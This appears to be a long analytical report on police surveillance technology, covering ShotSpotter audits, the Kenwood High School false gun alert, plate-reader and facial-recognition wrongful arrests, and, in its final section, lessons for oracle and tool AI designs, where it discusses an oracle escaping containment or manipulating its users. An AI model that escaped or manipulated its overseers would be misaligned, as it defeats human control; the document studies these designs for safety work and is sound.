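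In one of these cases, a man crossing the street made a rude gesture at passing officers and shouted obscenities. The officers noticed a heavy object in his front pocket. They wrote that they believed it might be a gun because of the "many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They patted him down but found no weapon. In another case, officers approached a car parked too far from the curb and did a pat-down, which they justified partly by calling the area violent. Again, they found no weapon. Only one of the 10 stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run from officers and thrown a loaded gun onto a roof.

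Under American law, officers may not stop someone just for being in a high-crime area, but they may consider the area along with other facts. An alert that turned up no evidence still adds to an area's reputation, so a street where people often set off fireworks can seem as dangerous as one with frequent shootings. The microphones do not depend on where police patrol, which avoids one cause of the feedback loops in crime forecasting. But the city had installed them in only 12 of its 22 police districts, and an area without microphones cannot build up a history of alerts.

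In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) uses Chicago's experience to argue that debates about police technology focus too narrowly on technical errors and improvements and overlook how automation changes police behavior. Counting what happened after each alert misses this effect, because officers may search someone who has no connection to any particular alert.

### New York's contract and its accuracy target

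The New York City Comptroller's auditors checked eight months of alerts from 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of them as shootings, depending on the month. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share | Average time at the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | Not reported |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes |

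The unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up about 427 hours that month, even if only one officer answered each of them. Yet ShotSpotter usually met the 90 percent performance target in its contract, because the target measures something else:

performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds).

Wrong alerts raise the vendor's score under this formula. In February 2022, the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and dismissed 5 others, for a score of 78 percent. If it had also sent 165 alerts about fireworks, its score would have risen to 90 percent. The formula also leaves out any shooting that the sensors missed and nobody reported, because the police can count a shooting as missed only if they learn about it some other way.

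The comptroller's office later refused to register the contract's renewal. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, it cited procurement rules and repeated the criticism that the vendor had an incentive to report too much and faced no penalty for false positives.

### Why a search that finds nothing is not proof of a false alert

Some of the 87 percent of New York alerts that were not confirmed as shootings may have been real gunfire. A person can fire into the air and drive away. A revolver does not eject its casings, and officers searching in the dark can overlook casings from other guns. Witnesses may not want to talk to the police. The New York Police Department also told the auditors that later investigation can confirm a shooting, although the department does not track how often this happens.

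Taken at face value, the June 2023 figures put the positive predictive value anywhere between 13 percent, if every unconfirmed alert was wrong, and 95 percent, if every one was right. A narrower estimate requires knowing how often officers find evidence after a real shooting. If *q* is that share, and police never confirm a false alert by mistake, then

positive predictive value = share of alerts confirmed / *q*.

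If officers find evidence after half of all real shootings (*q* = 0.5), 26 percent of the June alerts were correct, and if they find it after a quarter, 52 percent were. A city could estimate *q* by checking how often officers recovered evidence from shootings that a security camera recorded.

Finding evidence of a crime does not prove that an alert was correct. Chicago's 4,556 gun-related cases include about 1,000 for unlawful use or possession of weapons or ammunition. Officers could have found some of these weapons or ammunition while responding to an alert set off by a firework.

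Audits can also compare alerts with 911 calls about gunfire, which are just as hard to confirm. In *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), the Pittsburgh City Controller reports that police classified 25 percent of alerts and 24 percent of 911 calls as unfounded. Officers wrote a report after 16 percent of alerts and 14 percent of calls. By these measures, the microphones and reviewers were about as reliable as residents who called 911.

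The Pittsburgh audit's more favorable figure is that 63 percent of alerts were "productive". This does not mean that police confirmed gunfire in 63 percent of cases, because the auditors counted an alert as productive if officers clearly recorded that no report was necessary, which was the most common outcome. The corresponding figure for 911 calls was 61 percent.

### The vendor's accuracy figures

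In a draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, the economists Topper and Ferrazares (2024) cite a claim on ShotSpotter's website that the system was 97 percent accurate across all customers from 2019 to 2021, with a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent. They add that nobody has tested these figures independently.

The company's false positive rate is hard to reconcile with police records. New York officers classified 5 percent of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, ten times the company's rate, and Pittsburgh's share was fifty times the company's rate. One possible explanation is that police departments seldom tell the company about wrong alerts. In New York, for example, reporting a missed shooting can earn the city a credit under the contract, but police have no similar reason to report an alert set off by fireworks. A low count of reported errors is weak evidence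 of a low error rate, as with Flock Safety's figure of nine wrong alerts per million.

The company argued that New York's auditors had focused on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only confirmed shootings as correct alerts, but it does not provide the missing evidence that the other alerts were correct.

### Shootings nobody reported, and minutes saved

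The strongest argument for gunshot detection is that many people who hear gunfire do not call the police. In June 2023, New York police confirmed 122 shootings after alerts, and 33 of them (27 percent) had no matching 911 call. The true share of unreported shootings is probably higher, because the police accept a 911 call as one form of confirmation, which makes shootings without a call less likely to be confirmed.

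Research published by the Brookings Institution and cited by the Chicago inspector general gives a much higher estimate of unreported gunfire. It found that only 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents in Washington, D.C., led to a 911 call. But Topper and Ferrazares explain that this kind of estimate uses ShotSpotter's own detections to measure how much gunfire occurred. If half of those detections were fireworks, and nobody called about the fireworks, residents would have reported about 25 percent of the real shootings, and most would still have gone unreported.

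Alerts also bring officers to the scene sooner. In New York, officers arrived an average of 3 minutes and 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes and 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. These times start when the police receive the report. The company takes 43 seconds to send an alert, so officers arrive an average of 4 minutes and 33 seconds after the gunshot. Callers also take time, as the police pointed out. An alert saves 55 seconds if the caller dials at once, and almost two minutes if the caller waits a minute.

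TribLive reported that responses to alerts in Pittsburgh were about 63 percent faster, which could matter a great deal to a person who is bleeding. About 1,400 of the Chicago alerts, less than 3 percent, led to a record of a homicide or an aggravated battery with a gun, the cases in which somebody was most likely to need urgent care. Residents had probably called 911 about many of these cases too.

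Police can be slow to respond even when an alert is correct. The Chicago Tribune (2024) describes a night in May 2023 when ShotSpotter correctly detected more than half a dozen shots in the Avalon Park neighborhood. It was a busy night, and officers took more than half an hour to arrive. They found Areanah Preston, a 24-year-old police officer and law student, fatally shot on her front lawn.

Studies of whole cities and counties have found little effect on violence. The Chicago inspector general cites a study of 68 large counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides, and a study of St. Louis that found no significant reduction in crime. In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80 percent while 911 calls about shots fell by about 30 percent. In Pittsburgh, 911 calls fell by half after the city introduced the system. If residents stop calling because they assume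 the system has detected the shots, police lose witnesses who could say what happened, even though they gain a location. The Pittsburgh figure is a simple comparison over time, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

### How alerts delayed other emergency calls

Even a correct alert takes officers' time. Topper and Ferrazares (2026) measured the effect on people in Chicago who called 911 about something else. After the city introduced ShotSpotter, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer to urgent calls unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9 percent. In the 2024 draft, which has very similar percentages, the delays were about one minute for dispatch and two minutes for arrival. About 3 percent of urgent calls lead to an arrest, so a 9 percent decline means roughly three fewer arrests per 1,000 calls.

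The study relies on the fact that Chicago did not turn on the microphones everywhere at once. Twelve districts received them at different times between January 2017 and May 2018, and ten never did. Suppose that officers took 13 minutes to arrive in two districts before the rollout. Afterward, they take 16 minutes in the district with microphones and 14 in the other. The second district shows that responses would have slowed by a minute anyway, so the estimated effect of the microphones is two minutes. In general,

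effect = (change in districts with microphones) − (change in districts without them).

Topper and Ferrazares applied this method, called difference-in-differences, to emergency calls from 2016 to 2022, adjusting for call type, date and hour.

The method works only if response times in both groups of districts would otherwise have followed the same trend. They might not have, because the city installed the system in its most violent districts first. Topper and Ferrazares found little sign of different trends in the year before each district received the system. Chicago also introduced police analysis centers and body cameras at around the same time, but accounting for these did not change the result much. The records lacked nearly half of the arrival times, so the arrival estimate is less certain. The dispatch times were complete and also showed the delay.

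The draft also has evidence on the cause. After the rollout, Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day. Each took about 20 minutes at the scene and usually involved more than three officers, for a total of around 75 officer-hours a day. If this was the reason for the delays, they should have been longer when fewer officers were working, and they were:

| Days in the district | Longer wait for dispatch | Later arrival |
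|---|---|---|
| More officers than usual | 14% | 8% |
| Fewer officers than usual | 27% | 17% |

Simple queueing theory predicts this pattern. In a basic model, a single patrol car takes jobs in the order they arrive, and both the arrival times and the job lengths are random. If the car is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait is *u* / (1 − *u*) times the average job length. Alerts that raise *u* from 60 to 65 percent increase the wait from 1.5 to about 1.9 job lengths, while alerts that raise it from 85 to 90 percent increase the wait from about 5.7 to 9. The same number of alerts therefore adds far more delay in a department that is already short of officers.

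In the districts that had microphones, each additional alert in a day was associated with a 6-second longer wait for dispatch and an 8-second later arrival. This is weaker evidence, because a violent day can produce both more gunfire and more emergency calls. These districts had about six alerts a day, so the alerts would account for a dispatch delay of about 36 seconds, a little over half of the full estimate.

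Police arrived 69 seconds later on calls for emergency medical services, and Chicago ambulance crews have to wait for police if the scene may be unsafe. Topper and Ferrazares cite earlier research in which a response one minute longer raised mortality by 8 to 17 percent. They did not measure deaths in Chicago, and many crews do not have to wait for police, so nobody knows whether the delays caused more deaths than faster responses to shootings prevented. They found no lasting change in the number of gun victims, gun arrests or solved gun crimes.

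More accurate software would reduce this harm only by removing false alerts. Many correct alerts would still send three officers to an empty street corner. A city could hire more officers, send fewer to each alert, or give an alert lower priority when no caller or camera supports it. Lowering the priority would free officers for other calls but sacrifice some of the speed that is the system's main benefit.

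Chicago switched off its microphones in September 2024, so the finding could be tested in reverse. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times in the areas that had been covered then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes. In *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, SoundThinking objects that this figure includes a citywide improvement and that the remaining difference is seasonal. The first objection is sound, but the second is plausible but unproven because the company's table covers only 12 months, too few to tell a seasonal pattern from a delayed effect of the shutdown. The rollout study is better evidence than either side's interpretation of these figures.

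Cities have drawn different conclusions. Detroit's council narrowly renewed its ShotSpotter contract in June 2026, as Kinchen (2026) reports in *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*. Chicago has been planning to test gunshot detection again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* (2026).

### Police gunfire at a boy with fireworks

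Most alerts end without a confrontation. Research in Chicago and Kansas City found no more police enforcement after alerts than after 911 calls, according to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice. But officers arrive expecting a gunman. In its order on ShotSpotter, the Chicago Police Department instructs officers to be aware that one or more offenders may still be there.

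At about 11:30 p.m. on January 25, 2024, three officers in a marked car answered an alert in Chicago's Auburn Gresham neighborhood, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024). A month later, the city's police oversight agency, the Civilian Office of Police Accountability, gave its preliminary account in *COPA Releases Video & Other Material from Officer-Involved Shooting* (2024). The officers saw a boy standing near a house. As one of them got out of the car, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired toward the boy but missed. The agency confirmed that the bang came from fireworks, that nobody had used a gun against the officers, and that police recovered no weapon. Police had initially reported that they fired at a "man" who had shot at them, according to Hochhauser, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,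 a digital rights group.

The Chicago Tribune reports that the sound behind the original alert was probably fireworks too. If so, both the software and the human reviewer had mistaken a firework for a gunshot. The alert and the bang the officer then heard were not independent signs of a gunman, though they seemed to be, because a boy who has set off one firecracker may well set off another. The second bang was as consistent with fireworks as with the gunfire reported in the alert.

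The alert brought the officers to the house. We can't know from one case whether the alert also made the officer quicker to shoot, as false reports of a gun did in Taylor's dispatch priming experiment. A sudden bang nearby could have startled an officer who was there for any other reason. If a neighbor had called 911 instead, the call-taker could have asked whether the noise might be fireworks.

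## Case reports of false alerts that led to armed stops and arrests

The firework incident in Auburn Gresham is a single event, so it cannot show how often officers fire after a mistaken alert. Case reports can show how a wrong output led to someone being handcuffed or jailed, and which safeguard failed. Audits rarely contain this detail. The Los Angeles inspector general counted 161 alerts for cars that were not stolen, but could not say what happened to the drivers.

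Cases usually become public because they ended badly, and the Institute for Justice's tally of plate reader errors has the same bias. Many details come from lawsuits, which present one side's allegations. The Kenwood High School case is unusually well documented because a school district timeline, a state investigation and body-camera footage supplement the students' complaint.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

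Baltimore County's schools use software from Omnilert to search images from existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the district introduced the system in 2023 and had connected more than 7,000 cameras by spring 2024. Trained staff in the district's safety office review each alert. If they validate it, they notify the police, and if they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

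The district's account leaves out an earlier check by Omnilert's monitoring staff. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that they review alerts before the district receives them. The alert about the bag of chips had therefore passed one human review before it reached the school system.

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home. The district gives this timeline for the evening:

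| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, that officer calls the local precinct. |
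| 7:23 | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Reviewers recognized the mistake in about two minutes. The principal contacted the school resource officer eleven minutes later, and police arrived six minutes after that. The review was fast enough, but the people who responded to the picture needed to know what the reviewers had decided.

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished his snack and put the bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police arrived. If so, the officers could no longer see the object that had caused the alert. He said they pointed their guns at him, then handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him.

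Body-camera footage confirms part of this account. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, it shows officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen. The students' complaint, summarized in Simpson's (2026) *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, describes a larger operation. It alleges that at least six police cars and eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four boys. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

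### Where the cancellation failed to arrive

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation of the incident in November 2025. It found that 15 people had received the Omnilert notification, five from the school system and ten from the county police, according to The Baltimore Banner. The cancellation could have stopped the response at four points but did not, according to the findings, the district's timeline and the lawsuit taken together.

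The principal opened the alert from a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the student's hand could cause a user to overlook the text saying that staff had canceled the alert. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

The district expects administrators to deal directly with its central security staff during an incident. The principal told investigators about trying to contact safety staff, who knew the alert was wrong, but called the school resource officer without getting an answer from them.

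*Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights organization representing the students, alleges that the principal sent the school resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking that it was still active, and that the officer forwarded it to county police. The district says only that the principal reported the alert and the officer called the precinct. If the allegation is right, the screenshot made the problem worse, because it would keep showing the original alert even if the app changed the alert's status to "canceled".

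The report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" mentioned neither the software's role nor the cancellation. Simpson writes that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. Yet the police facilitator had helped to cancel the alert 11 minutes before the school resource officer heard about it. Someone in the police department therefore knew about the cancellation, but the precinct that sent the cars did not.

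At least some officers learned that the report came from software. According to the complaint, one said "It's the Omnilert" after the searches, but this does not establish what the officers knew on the way there. In Taylor's simulator experiment, a report of a gun more than doubled mistaken shootings, and the officers at Kenwood were responding to much the same report.

### Why rare lapses become likely

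Under the district's procedure, a canceled alert required no further action. This works only if everyone who received the alert either notices the cancellation or knows not to call the police independently. The risk of failure therefore grows with the number of recipients, even when each of them is careful.

Let *N* be the number of canceled alerts, *n* the number of people who receive each one without having to review it, and *ε* the chance that any one of them mistakenly reports a canceled alert to police. Then

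expected number of mistaken reports = *N* × *n* × *ε*.

Suppose that reviewers cancel 2,000 alerts, 12 other people receive each one, and each recipient has a one in 10,000 chance of mistakenly reporting it. The expected number of mistaken reports is 2.4. Sending each alert to six people instead of 12 would halve that number. A dispatcher who checked each alert's status and caught 95 percent of the mistakes would reduce it from 2.4 to 0.12.

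These figures are invented, but the Banner reports that Baltimore County staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 percent of which required contacting the police. With that many alerts, even a very small failure rate can eventually produce an armed response. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

### What the reviewers' record shows

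Matthews reports that, according to the state investigation, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the district, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

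The lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the investigation did not establish this, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a realistic toy gun may be reasonable even if staff decide not to call the police. Still, judging by the figures, human reviewers almost certainly prevented many unnecessary police responses.

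The Kenwood alert gave a 90 percent probability of a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). If the system were well calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with that score would be right. The district's experience shows that its typical alert was not 90 percent likely to be right, but it doesn't show how often alerts with a 90 percent score were right. Staff would need that record to know how seriously to take the score. Without it, the score looks like a measurement of the danger, but it may only measure how closely an image resembles the software's training examples.

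Omnilert's reviewers forwarded the picture, but district and police reviewers recognized that there was no threat. Allen, who saw it after the search, told The Baltimore Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips." An Omnilert spokesperson told the Banner that lighting and other problems made the bag look like a gun.

In footage described by WMAR-2 News, officers gather around the image after searching Allen, and several conclude that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. This suggests that showing officers the picture before they arrived might have helped, although these officers already knew that Allen had no gun, which made the picture much easier to interpret correctly. A fair test would show the same picture to officers who did not know the outcome.

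The inspector general's report also contradicts the popular explanation that the software detected the blue chip bag itself as a threat. According to the report, the software reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, with an unidentified object extending slightly beyond the fingers near hip or pocket level. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. Training the software to recognize bags of chips might therefore not prevent another false alert, because a phone or a set of keys held the same way could also trigger one.

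### Whether anyone's part of the system failed

The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by alerting people who then checked the image, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. County police said their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

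Each statement could be true of the speaker's own part of the response. The software sent an alert for review, the reviewers canceled it, and the officers answered a report of an armed person. None of these steps required anyone to check whether the cancellation had reached everyone who could start a response. The official explanation focuses mainly on the principal's departure from the procedure. But the inspector general could not verify that the in-person training had taken place as described, because the district provided no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the system, and nobody had received individual training.

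On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. They allege that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They seek damages and an order barring the district from using such software until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

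The district had a review procedure, and reviewers followed it and canceled the alert, so that wording is too strong if it means that no procedure existed. Official findings do support the narrower claim that the procedure did not prevent a canceled alert from causing an armed response. Matthews reports that state investigators found weaknesses that let people pass previously canceled alerts to police as possible active threats. A court will still have to decide whether this makes any of the defendants legally responsible.

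The students also raise the question of race. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it considers objects and not a person's race or gender. This reasoning is incomplete, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes about objects in darker hands, for example in poor light. Investigators would have to compare error rates by skin tone to find out whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students. No test of the software could answer that question, because it is about people's judgment.

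### Changing the procedure or reminding people of it

The district promised to add reminders about Omnilert to its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior safety staff. Police agreed to remind school resource officers of their after-hours procedures. These measures address what the principal and the resource officer did, but they still rely on everyone remembering the rule when they are frightened.

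The inspector general also recommended that all staff view alerts in the Omnilert app instead of through text messages, so that everyone sees the same format. This would help if the app keeps the cancellation visible while someone enlarges an image, but staff could still take a screenshot or describe the image over the phone.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes that software automatically record every cancellation in the dispatch system. Dispatchers would have to verify an alert's status before sending officers, and would tell officers when a report came from an AI system. At Kenwood, this check could have stopped the response even after the principal and the school resource officer had both missed the cancellation, but only if the dispatcher could connect the report of a "suspicious person with a weapon" with the school's alert.

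The organization also proposes requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. But reviewers can cancel an alert about a real gun, and a principal who sees a gun should not have to wait for their agreement. A sensible rule could require agreement when the only evidence is the canceled image, but let anyone who has seen a weapon in person report it at once.

Missed guns are a serious concern for schools. Matthews describes a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The suit alleges that Omnilert's software was running but did not identify the attacker's handgun before the first shots. Raising the alert threshold could make such failures more common, but making sure cancellations reach the police can prevent armed stops without making the software less sensitive.

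False alarms in the county continued after retraining. One evening a few weeks after the Kenwood stop, an Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School (WMAR-2 News, *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*). Staff moved students to another area while officers searched the school and found no weapon. The report does not describe officers detaining anyone. The same kind of software error can have different consequences depending on whether police arrive to search a building or to confront a particular person.

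### A wrong database entry and a misread digit

A license plate reader alert led police to stop Amber Newell, a Milwaukee woman, at gunpoint on Interstate 94 in Wisconsin. KSBY's *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* (2026) attributes the stop to a database error and reports that she lost two jobs as a result.

In the Institute for Justice's example from Sherwood, Arkansas, a camera misread a digit, and officers could have caught the error by comparing the alert with the plate on the car. But if the database wrongly lists the driver's actual plate, the two will match, and the comparison may make an officer more confident that the car is stolen.

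Officers who release a driver after such a stop know that the entry is wrong, but other patrols can still receive the same alert until someone corrects the list. This resembles the failure at Kenwood, where some people had already established that the alert was wrong. In both cases, the correction has to reach everyone who can still act on the mistake. A police department that records only whether an officer checked the plate would miss this problem.

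### Facial recognition matches that police treated as identifications

Facial recognition gives police more time to check than a gun or plate alert does. Investigators submit a picture of an unknown person, and software searches a database for similar faces. Many departments have a lead-only policy, under which investigators can look into a person the software matches but can't make an arrest on the match alone. The policy relies on investigators to look for independent evidence.

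Police need evidence beyond a face match because a large database contains many people who look alike. Suppose police search ten million photographs with software that wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. The search will produce about ten false matches on average, even if the offender is not in the database. Software that always returns the most similar faces will still return someone even then, however poor the resemblance.

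#### Robert Williams in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, for the 2018 theft of watches from a store. A state police search had matched a blurry still from the store's security video to his driver's license photograph. The report on the match warned that it was "an investigative lead only" and did not provide probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The New York Times reported the case in June 2020.

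Detectives then put Williams's picture in a set of six photographs and showed the set to a security contractor. She picked Williams, but she had not been in the store during the theft and had only watched the same video. Her choice therefore repeated the software's comparison of a poor image with a photograph, without adding any eyewitness evidence.

Police arrested Williams without first establishing where he had been at the time of the theft. Urgency cannot explain the omission, because almost ten months passed between the facial recognition search and the arrest. They held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, Williams held the image from the store next to his own face, and a detective conceded that the computer must have got it wrong.

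Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. The settlement bars its police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition result, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. The lineup rule is important because detectives had treated a lineup as corroboration of the match despite the earlier warning.

#### Trevis Williams in New York

Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, in April 2025 after a similar sequence of events. A woman had told police that a delivery man exposed himself to her in a Manhattan building that February. Police ran a security camera image through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches. The woman then picked Williams from a photo lineup.

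The New York Times reported in August 2025 that the witness had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams. Location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time. Police had a written warning that the match was not probable cause, but they arrested him based on the lineup, without resolving the difference in size or establishing where he had been. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

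Unlike the contractor in Detroit, the woman had seen the offender herself, so her identification added evidence. But it was weaker than it appeared, because the software had selected Williams for his facial resemblance to the man in the video. A witness looking for that man was more likely to choose Williams by mistake than someone police had found through, for example, a fingerprint.

#### Why a lineup can add so little

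The effect on the strength of a lineup can be calculated. Let *g* be the chance that a witness picks the suspect if the suspect is guilty, and *i* the chance that the witness picks the suspect if the suspect is innocent. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of guilt after the lineup = odds before it × *g* / *i*.

Suppose a match leaves a 10 percent chance (odds of 1 to 9) that police have the right man, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80 percent of the time. In a fair lineup of six similar people, a witness who always picks someone would choose an innocent suspect one time in six. An identification would then multiply the odds of guilt by 4.8, raising the chance of guilt to about 35 percent.

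An innocent suspect may look much more like the offender than the other five do, because software chose him for his resemblance. If witnesses pick him half the time, the identification multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.6. The chance of guilt rises from 10 to 15 percent, so about 85 in 100 such arrests would still be wrong.

The numbers are invented, but they show why police should look for evidence that does not depend on facial resemblance. A phone's location, a work record or a large difference in height can contradict a match even when the faces look almost identical. Police could have compared the woman's description with Trevis Williams's height and weight before arresting him.

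The two arrests show that a warning on the report is not enough to ensure a meaningful check, though two cases are too few to establish how often detectives ignore lead-only policies. A department could instead require detectives to list at least one piece of independent evidence before they seek an arrest, and state that a lineup based on the match does not count.

### A detector that a school switched off

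A different weapons detector gave many false alerts at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, and the school switched it off. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) describes the system, Wi-AI, which the company CurvePoint was testing there. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the objects they carry change radio waves, and software looks for patterns that suggest a hidden weapon. The system can alert staff by text, email or an online dashboard.

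Wi-AI had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, which might have let it use the system as its main security check. The superintendent said the results were nowhere near that, and the district will get a refund. CurvePoint's chief executive blamed environmental conditions and described the school as a test site, not an operational deployment.

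Even with 95 percent accuracy, the system could have raised many false alerts. If that meant wrongly flagging one harmless student in 20, a school with 1,500 students would have about 75 false alerts every morning. Staff could not treat each one as an emergency. Without a quick second check, such as looking in the student's bag, they would soon start to ignore the system.

TechSpot does not mention any police response to the alerts at Hempfield, but there may have been one. The test also had advantages unrelated to the software's accuracy. The school kept using its walk-through weapons detector, so it did not have to rely on Wi-AI for security. It could record errors and stop the test if there were too many. In Baltimore County, the software was already connected to every school and sent its alerts to police employees as well as school staff.

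A school testing a new weapon detector could measure how often its alerts are wrong before sharing them with anyone who might send armed officers. Staff would still have to report any real weapon they found. The delay would not make the software more accurate, but it would keep false alerts from leading to armed stops during the test.

### The cases compared

The table lists the first error separately from the safeguard that could have stopped it. The sequence of events in the Kenwood entry comes from the official timeline, but the handcuffing of all four students is still only an allegation in the lawsuit.

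| Case | First error | Safeguard that failed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School, Maryland | Software mistook a student's hand and a bag of chips for a possible gun | Reviewers canceled the alert, but the cancellation did not stop the principal's report or the dispatch | Police held Allen at gunpoint, handcuffed and searched him; the complaint alleges that they handcuffed all four students |
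| Parkville High School, Maryland | False gun alert | Review before the police response | Staff relocated students while officers searched the school |
| Interstate 94, Wisconsin | Database error | Correction or confirmation of the entry before the stop | Stop at gunpoint and the reported loss of two jobs |
| Sherwood, Arkansas | Camera misread a digit | Comparison of the alert with the actual plate | Police stopped or detained an innocent person |
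| Robert Williams, Detroit | False facial recognition match | Independent evidence, which police replaced with a lineup shown to someone who had only seen the video | Arrest and about 30 hours in custody |
| Trevis Williams, New York | False facial recognition match | Comparison with the witness's description and a check of his whereabouts | Arrest and more than two days in jail |
| Hempfield Area High School, Pennsylvania | Detector flagged ordinary school items | None known; the school ended the test | No armed response reported |

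## What the police evidence implies for oracle and tool AI

The gun detector at Kenwood High School had no goal of its own, deceived nobody and controlled no machinery. It sent a mistaken message to people who were ready to act on it, and some of them did not know that reviewers had canceled it. Designs for oracle and tool AI try to remove goals, deception or the power to act, so the case bears on them directly. The argument has four steps:

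1. A system with no goal, no intention to deceive and no means of acting contributed to serious harm.
2. Serious harm therefore does not require a goal, deception or the power to act.
3. What the harm did require was a wrong or outdated message and a recipient ready to act on it.
4. A design that removes goals, deception and the power to act can still produce wrong messages for ready recipients, so it cannot prevent serious harm by itself.

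Nobody would have handcuffed the student if the principal and the police had not made mistakes, so a defender of oracle AI could object to the first step. But every oracle proposal also relies on people to act on the answers, and those people will make mistakes too. One good case is enough for the argument, but it doesn't show how often such harm happens, which depends on the response chain.

### Short answers and honest errors

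License plate alert software is already close to a low-bandwidth oracle. It either sends an alert or doesn't, and no alert can persuade an officer to give the software more power. The restriction prevents manipulation, as Armstrong and O'Rourke intended.

The only dangerous event in their model is the oracle's escape. A wrong answer reduces the oracle's reward but does not count as a danger. They do advise users to choose questions whose best answer stays the same once people have read it.

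The question "Is this plate on the hot list?" easily passes this test, because an alert does not change the list. It also has only two possible answers. Plate alerts therefore satisfy both of the paper's main recommendations, yet police have held innocent drivers at gunpoint after receiving them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle because a solution for the hardest case should also cover the easier ones. This reasoning works for manipulation, which weaker systems are worse at, but not for honest errors, which weaker systems make more often. For each answer on a list of permitted answers, the operators should therefore also work out what the recipient would do if that answer were false.

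### Accurate forecasts that still send police to the wrong person

The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but it can still be mistaken, and even a well-calibrated forecast can lead to harm. Suppose such an oracle watches a school's cameras and estimates a 30 percent chance that a student is holding a gun. If the estimate is well calibrated, seven of every ten students with that score are unarmed. Officers who treat all ten as armed will confront seven unarmed students.

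The design also learns only from answers that nobody reads. In a school, this would mean occasionally ignoring a possible gun, which no principal would accept. Alerts about stolen cars do not need to be hidden, because the police response does not change whether a car is stolen. A police department could check a random sample of these alerts afterward to learn how many were right. Hiding answers is most useful when the response changes the outcome, as with a forecast that someone will commit a violent crime, but those are often the cases in which ignoring a correct answer is most dangerous.

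### Tools whose users can check the output

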